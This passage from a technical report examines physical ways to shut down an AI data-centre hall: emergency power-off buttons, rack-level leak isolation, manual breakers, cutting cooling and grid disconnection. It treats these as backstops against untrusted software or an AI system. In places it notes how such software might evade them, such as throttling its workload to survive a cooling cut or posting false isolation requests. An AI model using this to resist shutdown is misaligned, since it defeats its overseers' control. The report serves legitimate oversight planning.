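People who work with these systems can be unsure what a button does. In the discussion that Donelan started after the New York failure, one participant thought that pressing it switched a room to emergency power. Adam Thompson, an infrastructure consultant, replied that in every room he knew of, the button turned everything off, sometimes including the lights. He added that he had never tested this.

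An operator can test much of the circuit without stopping any work. In the hypothetical hall, with the feeds arranged as above, technicians could trip one distribution unit at a time while the racks ran on their other feeds. That would show whether each breaker opens, but not whether one press opens them all and shuts down the UPS. The only way to test that is to press the button with the whole hall connected, ideally before customers move in.

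If an operator repeated the full test later and restoration took seven hours, as in California, the hall would lose about 32,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $97,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The operator could avoid most of that loss by testing during maintenance that requires a shutdown anyway.

### How common accidental presses are

The best-known figure on accidental presses comes from Ponemon Institute's *National Survey on Data Center Outages* (2010), which covered 453 people responsible for data centres in the United States. Ninety-five per cent of their organisations had suffered an unplanned outage in the previous two years. Among the 80 per cent of respondents who knew at least some of the causes, 51 per cent named "accidental EPO/human error", or about 41 per cent of everyone surveyed. That category would also include someone unplugging the wrong cable, so the share who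 had seen an accidental press could be much smaller.

In a 2013 follow-up, 48 per cent of respondents who knew the causes chose the same category, according to Mission Critical Magazine's *Unplanned Outages Still a Challenge for Data Center Professionals*. Both figures are now old, and the 2010 survey predates the code change that let owners move or remove the button.

These outages tended to be cheap by industry standards. Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Data Center Outages* (2011) put the average cost of an outage at about $506,000 and found that outages from accidents and human error cost the least. This may be because a mistaken press usually leaves no equipment to replace.

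Recent surveys are less specific about buttons. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in April and May 2026 for *Global Data Center Survey 2026*. Fewer than half reported an outage in the previous three years. Power problems, which could be anything from a failed battery to a pressed button, were still the leading cause of outages with a significant impact.

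Even less data is available on AI work. In Uptime Institute's *Global Annual Data Center Survey 2025*, only 29 respondents answered a question about outages that had affected AI training, and 24 answered for inference (running trained models for users). These samples are too small to give a reliable rate of accidental presses in AI halls.

Even a low rate of accidental presses would matter to a large operator. If people pressed each hall's button by mistake once every 50 years on average, a campus with 100 halls would lose power to one hall about twice a year.

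### Covers, keys and bypasses

The safeguards against an unwanted press differ greatly in how much they hinder a genuine one.

A cover is the cheapest safeguard and takes about a second to lift. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* recommends a clear one, preferably with an alarm. A cover keeps people from pressing the button by bumping into it. One engineer in the discussion that Donelan started described a crew carrying drywall who backed into an uncovered button. Another recalled an operator who stood in front of a button to protect it from visiting schoolchildren, then leaned back and pressed it.

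Covers don't help much when someone presses the button on purpose but misunderstands what it does. People have often mistaken EPO buttons for door releases. One company owner read a smudge between "power" and "off" on a sign as a dash, and pressed the button to turn off the emergency power. A clearer label would have prevented that without hindering anyone in a real emergency.

A cover also doesn't stop a saboteur, as Denison showed. A locked room might stop one who has no way in, but Denison had a valid door code. The lock also delays everyone else, so a shutdown that should take a tenth of a second takes ten minutes if the only person with a key is ten minutes away.

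A bypass gives the most protection against false activations, but anyone who needs the button in an emergency must first know that the bypass is on and how to remove it. A bypass makes sense during a test, with a visible warning and a time limit. Keeping it on permanently, as Trinity did, effectively removes the button, even though it is still on the wall.

An alarm that sounds as the power goes off has almost no such drawback. In New York, staff could have learned from it what had happened, saving much of the 84 minutes. After a deliberate shutdown, it would help confirm that the circuit had operated, although someone would still have to check that the racks were off.

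### The button as a deliberate shutdown tool

The main advantage of a physical control is that it works without computer access, and the California case is good evidence for this. Denison had lost his computer privileges, yet he turned off most of a data centre within minutes. Someone locked out by an intruder or an AI system could do the same. But so could a single angry employee, and an operator who makes the button easier to use helps both.

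Neither case shows how well a button would work in an AI hall. The accounts don't include how long the computers took to stop after the button was pressed, and neither site had anything like 8 MW of liquid-cooled racks with their own batteries. In California part of the data centre stayed on, and in New York the button controlled a single distribution unit. The cases are also a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often a button fails. They became news because the buttons worked, whereas a press that did nothing would cause no outage and might never become public.

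Denison's failure to stop the grid shows why the choice of target matters. Cutting power to a room stops its computers, but the service they provide may continue elsewhere, as an AI model running in several halls would.

The power also came back within hours in both cases, because the staff wanted it back. *Controls POR* warns that after an emergency power-off in one computer room at Fermilab, the US particle-physics laboratory, nothing will power on until staff press a separate reset button and reset two breakers, in consultation with experts. These steps prevent an automatic restart when the grid supply returns, but they would not stop staff who wanted the computers running again. To keep a hall off against their wishes, someone would have to padlock the breakers open and keep the keys.

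## Cutting power to racks and rows after a coolant leak: Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems

Pressing an EPO button because one rack is leaking would also stop the other 63 racks in the hypothetical hall. NVIDIA has published a more selective response for its GB200 and GB300 systems. It cuts power to a single tray, rack or row, usually without waiting for a person to act. An operator could use the same equipment to cut power to a rack for any other reason.

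Leaks need a fast response because the coolant conducts electricity. It is usually treated water mixed with propylene glycol, and it flows close to circuit boards and a metal bar carrying more than 2,000 amperes. Escaped coolant can short-circuit a board immediately or corrode it over weeks, and it can run into the trays below.

NVIDIA's *Leak Detection*, a guide for administrators, includes a sample log with four alerts from two compute trays between 27 December 2025 and 30 January 2026. The software rated all four as large, and each cleared in less than two minutes. The log doesn't show whether the alerts came from real leaks, tests or false readings.

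### NVIDIA's fault table, from tray to row

Each tray's management controller reads leak sensors at the tray's cold plates and inner coolant pipes. Sensing ropes and spot sensors elsewhere in the racks, along the pipes and around the coolant distribution units report to the building management system (BMS). NVIDIA provides a fault table that lists how the tray controllers, its Mission Control software and the BMS should each respond to a leak.

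When a compute tray leaks, its controller starts a shutdown timer and alerts Mission Control. The table doesn't give the timer's length, but a delay could let the operating system shut down properly. If a switch tray, which links the rack's GPUs to each other, leaks, Mission Control turns it off over the management network. It also notifies the BMS and opens a service ticket for someone to inspect the tray. The BMS takes no action and the breakers stay closed, so the metal bar behind the wet tray remains live at about 50 volts.

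When Mission Control detects a leak in a rack, it immediately turns off the direct-current output of the power shelves and alerts the building management system (BMS). The BMS then opens every breaker that feeds the rack and closes the coolant valves on the supply and return pipes. Cutting the power first keeps the chips from overheating when the coolant stops.

If the BMS detects the rack leak through its own sensors, it opens the breakers and closes the valves itself, then notifies Mission Control. The table lists no action for Mission Control in this case, so the shelves go off only because they lose their input. A rack with its own batteries could stay live, with coolant on it, for another one to four minutes unless the batteries are designed to disconnect too.

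For a row leak, the BMS opens the breakers of every rack in the row and shuts down the row's CDU. If the hypothetical hall has rows of eight racks, this stops 576 GPUs and removes about 1 MW of load. One CDU could plausibly serve such a row, because Supermicro offers an in-row model that can remove 1.3 MW of heat, and eight racks like Lenovo's put about 0.9 MW into the liquid.

Nobody has to approve cutting power to a rack or row. People must inspect leaking trays and, after a larger leak, find the source, dry the equipment and restore the power. The table also calls for an on-site inspection when a sensor fails or gives a false reading. The racks keep running in the meantime, possibly with no working leak detection.

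### How many leaking trays it takes

Mission Control treats tray leaks as a rack leak once three devices in the same rack are leaking, according to the software's manual (NVIDIA, 2025). If only one or two are leaking, only those devices are powered off. At three, Mission Control powers off the whole rack and sends the BMS a request to isolate it, which means cutting both its electricity and its coolant.

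The manual also describes optional policies that extend the power-off to the row when five devices leak, to the room when seven do and to the building when eleven do. The hypothetical hall has 1,728 trays, counting 18 compute trays and nine switch trays per rack, so leaks in seven of them, or 0.4 per cent, could turn off the entire hall.

These wider rules trigger a power-off but not electrical isolation, so racks that don't meet the threshold of three would be shut off by software command with their breakers still closed. The wider rules are also less likely to apply now, because the default policy is the rack-level one, which has no rules for rows, rooms or buildings, according to NVIDIA's release notes for Mission Control 2.1.0. Administrators can change the thresholds or write their own rules.

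### How one control system asks another to cut the power

This arrangement requires a Mission Control licence and a compatible BMS, which the customer has to provide. The two systems exchange readings and requests through a message server.

NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025) defines one signal for requesting a rack's electrical isolation and another for confirming it, with a second pair for the coolant. Administrators can therefore tell whether the building management system has reported carrying out a request. Because that report could be wrong, it makes sense to also check the power meters on the rack's circuits, which should read zero if the breakers have opened.

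NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, which covers a newer version of the connection, leaves the final decision to the BMS. NVIDIA expects the BMS to act on isolation requests but recommends that it check any outside command against preset safety limits before carrying it out. A facilities team that controls the BMS could therefore refuse to cut power to racks, or cut it without the cooperation of the software that runs the computers.

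Messages can get lost, and the sender gets no confirmation of delivery. The newer guide's solution is to repeat each message every 100 seconds, so a lost isolation request could leave a wet rack live for more than a minute and a half. Each side also sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to show it is still connected, every ten seconds in the newer guide and every five in the 2025 specification. A missing heartbeat indicates that the connection has failed, but it doesn't open any breakers.

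Leak isolation can also fail because of setup errors. The BMS and Mission Control must use the same identifier for each rack, and NVIDIA warns that isolation won't work correctly if the identifiers differ. In the worst case, the BMS could cut power to a dry rack and leave the leaking one on.

The 2.1.0 release notes describe a fault in how Mission Control detects leaks. The software looks for particular words in leak messages, and the wording had changed on GB300 systems. Under some configurations, this could stop it from detecting leaks properly. NVIDIA's automated tests missed the change. Until a permanent fix arrived, administrators had to add the new wording to a configuration file and restart the service.

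Under the newer guide, AI agents can also use the message server to request changes in coolant temperature. NVIDIA intends the server to restrict each outside program to its own set of messages. If an operator set those permissions incorrectly, an agent meant to adjust the cooling might be able to post false leak readings or isolation requests.

Isolation by command needs working control networks and working software at both ends, unlike a hardwired circuit such as the one behind an EPO button. Leak detectors often have relay contacts, so a designer could connect one directly to a rack's shunt trips, but no software check would then prevent a false alarm from cutting the power.

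### Where a rack's current is practical to switch

The same power can require a very large switch or a small one, depending on the voltage. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, a 130 kW rack draws about 180 amperes in each phase:

130,000 W ÷ (√3 × 415 V) ≈ 181 A

That is about 23 amperes per feed if spread evenly across eight feeds. The breakers can be small. ABB's *Powering the AI Revolution* advertises one for tap-off boxes that carries up to 125 amperes, can interrupt a short circuit of 50,000 amperes, and takes up about 27 millimetres per phase.

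After the power shelves, the current is about 13 times as large:

130,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 2,400 A

The current would be 2,600 amperes at the 50 volts of the GB200's own power bar. A mechanical breaker for that current is roughly the size of a microwave oven, and a full rack has no room for one. The power shelves can instead switch off their output electronically. The rack's eight shelves contain 48 power supplies, so each supply handles about 50 amperes. However, the command to switch off still arrives over the management network.

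NVIDIA's GB200 user guide describes the shelves as fully redundant, so half of them can carry the load, whereas Huntington and Tu treat six of the eight feeds as enough. Four 33 kW shelves can supply 132 kW. If each shelf has its own feed, the rack could keep running until someone opens a fifth breaker.

Tap-off breakers can cut power on command only if they have a remote operating mechanism, such as a shunt trip or a motor. After a shunt trip, someone has to reset the breaker by hand, whereas a motorised breaker can open and close remotely. Closing it remotely speeds up recovery after a false alarm, but also makes it easier to restore power against the wishes of whoever cut it, so a shunt trip is better for keeping a rack off.

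Some halls feed their racks from a remote power panel, a cabinet of breakers near the row, instead of from tap-off boxes. The companion guide gives a shunt trip on such a panel as an example of equipment that the BMS can report on. The breaker in that example supplies three loads, so tripping it would cut power to all three. Racks can be isolated individually only if each has its own dedicated breakers.

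### What changes at 800 volts

NVIDIA plans to supply racks with 800 volts of direct current because the 54-volt design is running out of room. According to NVIDIA, the copper bars and power shelves start to reach physical limits above about 200 kW per rack, which corresponds to 3,700 amperes. At 800 volts the hypothetical hall's racks would draw much less current:

130,000 W ÷ 800 V ≈ 160 A

Huntington and Tu describe feeds of 125 amperes for the first such halls. Two would power a 130 kW rack, with a third as a spare. The hypothetical hall would then have 128 to 192 tap-off breakers instead of 512, so turning it off by hand would take much less work. Larger racks will reduce this advantage. A future 1 MW rack would draw 1,250 amperes at 800 volts, as much as the busway for a whole row can carry in Huntington and Tu's design.

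Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current. When a breaker's contacts separate, current continues to flow through the air between them as an arc. Alternating current falls to zero twice in every cycle, which helps the arc go out. A breaker designed only for alternating current could therefore fail to stop a DC arc, so the breakers need a DC rating suitable for 800 volts.

Designers can choose between moulded-case breakers, which are mechanical, and solid-state breakers, which stop the current with semiconductors. Huntington and Tu consider moulded-case breakers more practical at first because they are widely available and engineers know them well. These breakers can take up to about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault. Solid-state breakers are much faster, but their semiconductors let a little current through even when off, so anyone working on the rack still needs a mechanical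 disconnect.

The planned connectors add another way to disconnect a rack. A contactor in the tap-off box closes only after the cable is locked in place at the rack. The release mechanism opens the contactor, cutting power to the rack end, before it releases the cable. Since the contactor opens when it loses its enabling signal, a designer could also route that signal through a hardwired switch for the whole row.

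Upstream, protective relays can detect a dangerously high current and shut down the converters that supply a row. If insulation is damaged, Huntington and Tu would allow an alarm without an immediate shutdown, to keep the service running. That could be a problem after a leak, because coolant can weaken insulation before it causes a large fault current. A site would still need leak sensors that can cut the power on their own.

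One version of the plan supplies several rows from blocks of about 4.8 MW, with a spare block that takes over when another fails. The hypothetical hall would need two such blocks for its computing racks. To turn the hall off at this level, someone would have to disconnect the spare as well as the two blocks, or the spare would pick up the load.

Most of this equipment is new. Huntington and Tu expected production of power racks, which supply 800 volts to the racks beside them, to begin in the third quarter of 2026, and the first row-level systems to follow a year later.

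### Arc flash and staff at the breakers

An arc flash is a burst of heat and light from current jumping through the air between conductors. It can burn someone standing at an open panel. Engineers measure the hazard as the heat reaching each square centimetre of skin. The usual threshold for protective equipment is 1.2 calories per square centimetre, roughly enough for a second-degree burn.

Schneider Electric's *Arc Flash Considerations for Data Center IT Space* says arc flash is a growing hazard in computer rooms because data centres are larger, racks are denser and electrical designs are more efficient. It also asks whether IT staff violate arc-flash rules just by turning off a breaker.

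NFPA 70E, the US standard for electrical safety at work, generally allows trained staff to operate a breaker without arc-flash clothing if the breaker is properly installed and maintained, its covers are closed, and it shows no sign of impending failure. Coolant dripping onto the breaker box could well count as such a sign. Staff would then need arc-rated clothing, a face shield and suitable gloves, or they could open a dry breaker further upstream. Tripping the breaker remotely is safer still.

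The hazard labels on electrical panels can also become outdated. In a webinar described in Grace Technologies' *800 VDC Is Coming to Data Centers*, the engineer Jim Phillips said that one new substation can raise nearby short-circuit currents by 20 per cent. Grace sells electrical safety products and benefits from this concern, but the physics is sound. A fast-growing AI campus should recalculate its hazards whenever its supply changes.

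The limited evidence on arc flash in 800-volt systems is fairly reassuring. *Schneider Electric studies 800 VDC data centre arc flash* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports simulations of two designs. With conversion to 800 volts in a rack beside the computers, the heat stayed well below 1.2 calories per square centimetre, even without protective devices. With a central converter for the facility, it could be slightly higher. Standard protective devices brought the risk broadly into line with that of common alternating-current systems.

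These simulations come from a manufacturer that hopes to sell the equipment, and no industry-wide standard for such systems existed in August 2026. Uptime Intelligence's *800V DC arc flash risks will depend on design* (2026) also treats the risk as dependent on design, not just voltage.

Much of the uncertainty comes from capacitors, which can release their energy into a fault within the first few milliseconds, before a mechanical breaker has opened. Each power supply in NVIDIA's first 800-volt power racks stores 1,200 joules to smooth power demand. Staff therefore have to let the capacitors discharge and test for voltage before they touch anything, even after every breaker is open.

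### Turning off the hypothetical hall in three ways

The following estimates are for today's alternating-current design, with 64 racks and eight feeds per rack. They exclude the time taken to decide and assume that the racks have no batteries.

| Method | What has to operate | Estimated time | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation requests for all racks | 512 remotely operated breakers | 1 to 10 seconds, or up to 100 seconds longer if a request is lost | Nothing outside the computing racks |
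| Opening the tap-off breakers by hand | The same 512 breakers | About 85 minutes for one person, or 21 minutes for four | Nothing outside the computing racks |
| EPO button | One button and its circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Network and storage equipment, and possibly the cooling |

The estimate for isolation requests assumes that the BMS handles all the racks at once. If it handled one per second, the last rack would go off after about a minute. The manual estimate assumes ten seconds per breaker. Tap-off boxes are often above the racks, so a person who needed a ladder might take 30 seconds for each one, or more than four hours in total. Putting on protective clothing first would add several minutes. It would be faster to turn off the whole hall by hand at the 32 distribution units, which would take one person about eight minutes.

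For a leak in one rack, isolation by command is the best of the three options because it stops 72 GPUs and leaves 4,536 running. In a shutdown of the whole hall, it would also leave the network and storage on, which could help investigators preserve records of what the computers had been doing.

A hardwired button is better when operators don't trust the control software, or when a job might restart on other racks during a slow shutdown. A hall can have both a button and control through the building management system (BMS), because a shunt trip responds to current from any source. The two can operate the same breakers through separate contacts. If the hall already has shunt trips for leaks, most of the extra work is wiring.

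## Loss of cooling: the Binghamton pump tests and the 2025 Chicago exchange outage

When a rack leaks, NVIDIA's procedure cuts the electricity before the coolant, so the chips never run without cooling. Cutting the coolant first would also stop most of the computing eventually, because chips protect themselves from overheating. How long this takes depends mainly on which part of the cooling fails. Busy chips slow down in about half a minute if coolant stops flowing through the racks, but the computers may keep running for an hour or more if the fault is in the building's chilled-water plant.

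### The Binghamton pump tests

In 2017, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia stopped the pumps of a liquid-cooled rack at Binghamton University in New York State while its servers were working. Engineers still cite their measurements, reported in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*.

The rack held 14 servers of three types, with processors rated at 80, 95 or 160 watts. They were air-cooled machines with cold plates added to the processors, and fans still cooled the memory, disks and other parts. Two pumps in series circulated a mixture of water and propylene glycol. In each test the team let the servers run normally for five minutes, then switched off both pumps. They turned the pumps back on once the chips reached a set temperature, to avoid damaging the chips.

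The 160-watt processors were the worst case. They began throttling, which means slowing themselves down to avoid overheating, after these times:

| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25 per cent | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

Load affected the time more than coolant temperature did. Starting with much colder coolant added only 11 seconds at full load, while cutting the load to a quarter more than doubled the time. The idle figures are less certain because the researchers also write that idle servers did not throttle at all.

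When the coolant stopped, the servers at first drew more power. Hot chips leak more current, which raised the power of a fully loaded processor by 6 per cent with 45 °C coolant, and the fans sped up. Power fell only when throttling began. A rising meter reading just after the coolant stops therefore doesn't mean that the computers are doing more work.

When the team stopped the pumps for 60 seconds at full load, the servers with 160-watt and 95-watt processors throttled, but those with 80-watt processors did not.

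Switching off just one pump cut the flow by 32 per cent but raised the temperature of a fully loaded chip only from 61.1 °C to 61.8 °C, far below the 87 °C at which it would throttle. The pumps had capacity to spare, since the system could serve 42 servers, but Alkharabsheh and colleagues estimated that one pump would keep the chips below 87 °C even with all 42 connected. Stopping a rack this way would therefore require stopping every pump that serves it.

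In another test, the team removed the workload from an overheating server while its pumps were still off. The chip cooled to a safe temperature and stayed on. The team proposed that operators could respond to a cooling failure by moving work to a machine with working cooling. The same effect is a drawback when cutting cooling to stop untrusted software, because the software could keep its machines running by doing less work.

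### Missing data on today's chips

A GPU in a current AI rack can use more than six times as much power as the largest processor in the Binghamton tests. In *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, requested research proposals for tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. The budget was about $350,000. Bids were due in December 2025, and work could start in April 2026 at the earliest.

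ASHRAE gives air-cooled servers a time constant of 5 to 10 minutes, which is roughly how long they take to get two-thirds of the way to a new temperature. It gives liquid-cooled servers at full load about 30 seconds until they throttle. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 30-second figure comes from the Binghamton tests, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

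The difference matters because many data centres have no battery backup for their chillers and pumps. An air-cooled hall usually has at least a minute, and often several, before its servers need to slow down, which gives generators time to start. ASHRAE's engineers warn that the same backup systems probably won't protect liquid-cooled servers.

They also want to know how a partial loss of flow affects high-power chips, and what happens at coolant temperatures from 20 °C to 50 °C. Another set of tests would stop the building's water supply to a CDU while the coolant kept circulating through the servers, with one, two or three minutes of stored cooling. Failure data from real sites would help too, but companies don't like to admit failures.

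Vendors give more dramatic figures. Vertiv claims that a high-power chip without coolant flow can reach its thermal limit "in under a second", but gives no test results to support this. The company sells backup power for coolant pumps, so it benefits from making the risk look urgent.

### Estimating the time to overheat

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a chip has after the flow stops:

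t = C × ΔT ÷ P

Here t is the time in seconds and P is the chip's power in watts. C is the heat capacity of the chip and the metal and liquid attached to it, in joules per kelvin. ΔT is the headroom, or how many kelvins (equivalently, degrees Celsius) the chip can warm before it throttles. The formula assumes that the power is constant and that all the heat stays in the chip, metal and liquid.

As an illustration, take a 1,000-watt chip with a heat capacity of 300 J/K and 40 K of headroom:

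300 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 12 seconds

The Binghamton results can be used to check the formula. The 160-watt processor was using about 140 watts and had about 26 K of headroom with 45 °C coolant. It throttled after 23 seconds, which implies a heat capacity of about 124 J/K. If the chip started 25 K cooler with 20 °C coolant, the formula predicts throttling after 45 seconds, but the measured time was 34 seconds. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish seconds from minutes, but not much more.

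The 1,000-watt chip in the example would overheat in one second only if its heat capacity were as low as 25 J/K, about that of 65 grams of copper. The cold plate on a large GPU probably weighs several times as much. Vertiv's figure might hold for the silicon alone, before heat has spread into the cold plate, but the cold plate still absorbs heat after the pump stops.

If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, all the water in the circuit absorbs heat, not just the few grams inside each cold plate. In the hypothetical hall, 64 racks like Lenovo's would put about 7.6 MW into the liquid. A tonne of water absorbs about 42 megajoules as it warms by 10 °C, equal to the hall's heat output over 5.5 seconds. Absorbing five minutes of heat with the same temperature rise would take about 54 tonnes of water.

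After the main breakers open, the hypothetical hall's UPS batteries can run it at full load for about five minutes, but only if coolant keeps flowing. Pumps without a backup supply stop at once. The chips would then throttle long before the batteries ran out, leaving less useful time for saving work than the battery rating suggests.

### Throttling, protective shutdown and damage

When liquid cooling failed in tests by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, the processors slowed down but did not switch off, and their temperature levelled off at the throttling point. Liquid had been removing about 75 per cent of each chip's heat and air the rest, so a slower chip could keep running on air cooling alone. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' warning that a data centre could go offline "almost instantaneously" if its liquid cooling fails.

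ASHRAE counts throttling as a failure because a throttled processor can't serve the customer properly. That definition suits a company selling a service, but not someone who needs the computing to stop, because a throttled chip is still running. In many large training runs the GPUs have to wait for each other at every step, so a few hot racks could slow the entire job without ending it.

If throttling doesn't lower the temperature enough, the hardware switches itself off at a higher limit. Liquid-cooled GPUs are more likely than the Binghamton processors to reach that point, because little air reaches the chips under their cold plates. Like a hard cut, a protective shutdown can lose unsaved work. Each machine shuts down separately, when it reaches its own limit.

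Loss of cooling can also damage hardware. According to Vertiv, memory, power regulators and storage may have weaker protection than the main chip, so they can go on heating after it has shut down. The company also claims that 30 seconds without coolant flow can permanently damage chips. The Binghamton team reported no damage after stopping the pumps for a minute, though its chips were much less powerful and the pumps were ready to restart.

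### Aurora, November 2025

The cooling failure with the widest effects in recent years happened at CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, about 50 miles from Chicago. CME Group rents space there for the computers that run its futures and options markets. CyrusOne said the building never lost power, so the failure shows that heat alone can disrupt a data centre, though this one is not an AI site.

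On 26 November 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors prepared the cooling towers, which release the building's heat outdoors, for freezing weather. Carrier Management (2025), drawing on a confidential report into the causes, says the workers switched the towers to a cold-weather mode without following the protocol. CyrusOne said publicly that they had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose.

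CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving Day, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME didn't announce that its markets had halted until 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. By then the temperature inside the data center had passed 38 °C despite the cold outside, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). An oil trader in Singapore thought the announcement was a hoax because prices were still updating, but the screen froze a few minutes later.

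CME said the first repairs led to the failure of several chillers. CyrusOne's *Data Centers* advertises a chiller plant with "N+2" redundancy for each hall, meaning two more units than the hall needs. Spare chillers help less when a single mistake affects the system they all depend on than when one unit breaks down. The site was about 20 years old, and Carrier Management reports that it had not automated critical functions, so there was little to stop a human error from overheating a room.

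CyrusOne restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. The markets were down for more than ten hours, and one of CME's trading platforms stayed offline for most of the next day. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because it expected a short outage based on the information it had.

That decision would have been easier after a power cut, when everyone can see that the computers are off. Overheating takes hours, and at each stage the staff can reasonably hope to fix the cooling. If someone cut the cooling to shut down a hall against its operator's wishes, the operator would have those hours to restart the chillers, hire portable ones or move the work elsewhere.

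### Three halls that overheated

On 29 August 2025, an electrical fault at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, shut down both computing equipment and cooling. The laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025), a set of slides from four days later, attributes the fault to a blown inverter in one UPS. The fault cut 1.2 MW of power and turned off up to 40 racks of computing equipment and up to 40 more of storage and infrastructure. It also triggered the shutdown of every chiller and water pump.

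The rest of the room overheated, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. They restarted the cooling after restoring power through a bypass. The laboratory had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS, and at the time of the meeting nobody knew why one failed UPS had stopped all three.

Google Cloud (2026) reviewed a cooling failure at a data centre it uses in the Netherlands. On 15 July 2026, US Pacific time, a three-millisecond voltage dip knocked the chiller controller offline. The chilled-water pumps stopped and did not restart, and construction work had made the backup cooling unavailable. The chillers still had power, but shut down because no water was flowing through them.

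| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | Alerts report network switches above 60 °C |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | Six storage clusters have shut down automatically |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 2 hours 36 minutes | Staff begin shutting down servers and network devices for one service |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | All the machines that staff can reach over the network are off |
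| 4 hours 41 minutes | Cooling is back to normal |
| 16 hours 18 minutes | The last affected customer servers are healthy again |

One row of racks had also lost power, so heat did not cause every failure. But most of the hall kept its power, and staff carried out the final shutdown through software. Switching the pumps from automatic to manual control restored the cooling. Google Cloud has since promised to improve how one of its services shuts down automatically when a hall overheats quickly.

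A power loss at another site was much more abrupt. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the grid supply to a London data centre and its generators failed to start. Machines across the affected zone went off about seven minutes later, when the UPS batteries ran out, according to a review by Google Cloud (2026).

The closest example to an AI hall comes from Nebius, which rents out computers for AI work. On 19 August 2026 a storm disabled the chilled-water loop at one of its US sites. Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis us central1 service disruption on august 19* (2026) reports that the halls overheated within about two hours. Servers, network switches and rack power systems then began shutting themselves down. Cooling returned about six hours after the storm.

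The storm also disabled the building management system (BMS). NVIDIA's procedure relies on a BMS to open rack breakers, so a site whose BMS has failed would need another way to open them.

Storage can fail early in these incidents, as it did in the Netherlands in November 2025, when some storage units went offline during a cooling fault in Microsoft's West Europe region. In a notice reproduced in MongoDB's *Partial outage in Azure West Europe* (2025), Microsoft warned that this could affect computers elsewhere in the region that relied on those units. A training job could therefore lose its checkpoint storage while its GPUs are still running.

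### Cooling in a deliberate shutdown

The fastest way to stop the hypothetical hall through its cooling would be to switch off the pumps in every CDU. Based on the Binghamton figures and the rough formula, busy chips would start to throttle after perhaps 10 to 30 seconds. Some would then switch off, while others might continue slowly. Lightly loaded chips could run for several minutes or longer. Stopping the hall by switching off the chillers instead would take longer, and how much longer would depend on how much cold water the site has stored.

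The order of failures would also be hard to control. If network switches overheat first, staff can no longer send shutdown commands or see which machines are still working. Google's staff could shut down only the machines they could reach.

The main advantage of stopping computers by cutting their cooling is that, as with an EPO button, nobody needs computer access. At Aurora, CyrusOne ran the cooling and its tenant, CME, ran the computers, so CyrusOne could have stopped them without CME's consent. But a landlord that runs the cooling usually controls the main breakers too, and opening those is faster and more certain if this also disconnects the batteries and generators. Cutting the cooling makes sense only as a last resort, for instance if the breakers are jammed or nobody can reach them safely, and only if the owner accepts the risk of damage.

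Restarting can also take extra work. CoreWeave, another company that rents out GPUs, had a power failure at one site in October 2026. Some racks developed cooling problems and needed coolant servicing before staff could safely restart them, according to notices collected in Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026). When the site had a cooling fault the next month, CoreWeave turned off some computers there to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026).

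In a planned stop, the cooling should go off last. A chip produces no more heat once it loses power, but some machines may stay on because a breaker failed to open or because their racks contain batteries. A busy chip without coolant may throttle in less than half a minute, and the batteries last longer than that.

An EPO button can cause this problem because the US electrical code lets one button cut both the power and the air conditioning. If the coolant pumps are also on that circuit, pressing the button stops the cooling for any rack still running on its own batteries. Briefly delaying the pump shutoff, where the local authority permits it, would avoid this.

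The pumps need little power. Vertiv recommends a dedicated UPS of 180 to 240 kilovolt-amperes for the CDUs of a site with up to 8 MW of liquid cooling, roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the hypothetical hall's computing load. This UPS should be separate from the one that feeds the racks, so that staff can disconnect the computers and leave the pumps on. They can switch the pumps off once the meters on every rack's circuits read zero and any rack batteries have run down.

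## Disconnection from the grid: Virginia in 2024 and the Texas law of 2025

Stopping a hall through its own breakers or pumps requires access to the building or its control systems, but a utility can cut the grid supply from outside. The computers usually keep running on batteries and generators after such a cut. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid because their own equipment had switched them to backup power.

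### What a utility can do

A utility can open the breakers on the lines that feed a site, or it can order the site's operator to use less power.

Control-room staff open substation breakers by remote signal. When a Northern Virginia line failed in 2026, breakers cut the current in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, according to findings from the utility Dominion published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. A deliberate cut takes longer, probably a few seconds to a minute, because someone has to choose the right breaker and confirm the order. A large campus usually has several incoming lines, and staff would have to open the breakers on all of them.

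The utility can't be very selective about what it disconnects. A single hall of about 10 MW may share its feeder, a medium-voltage line from the substation, with homes and shops that would also lose power. On a large campus, the utility can usually disconnect only the whole site or a large part of it.

An order to use less power is slower than disconnection and depends on the customer obeying it. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, the grid operator PJM warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. It never gave the order, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT pays some customers to cut their demand within 10 or 30 minutes in an emergency (Butler 2026, *ERCOT Operations*).

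### What else would have to be cut

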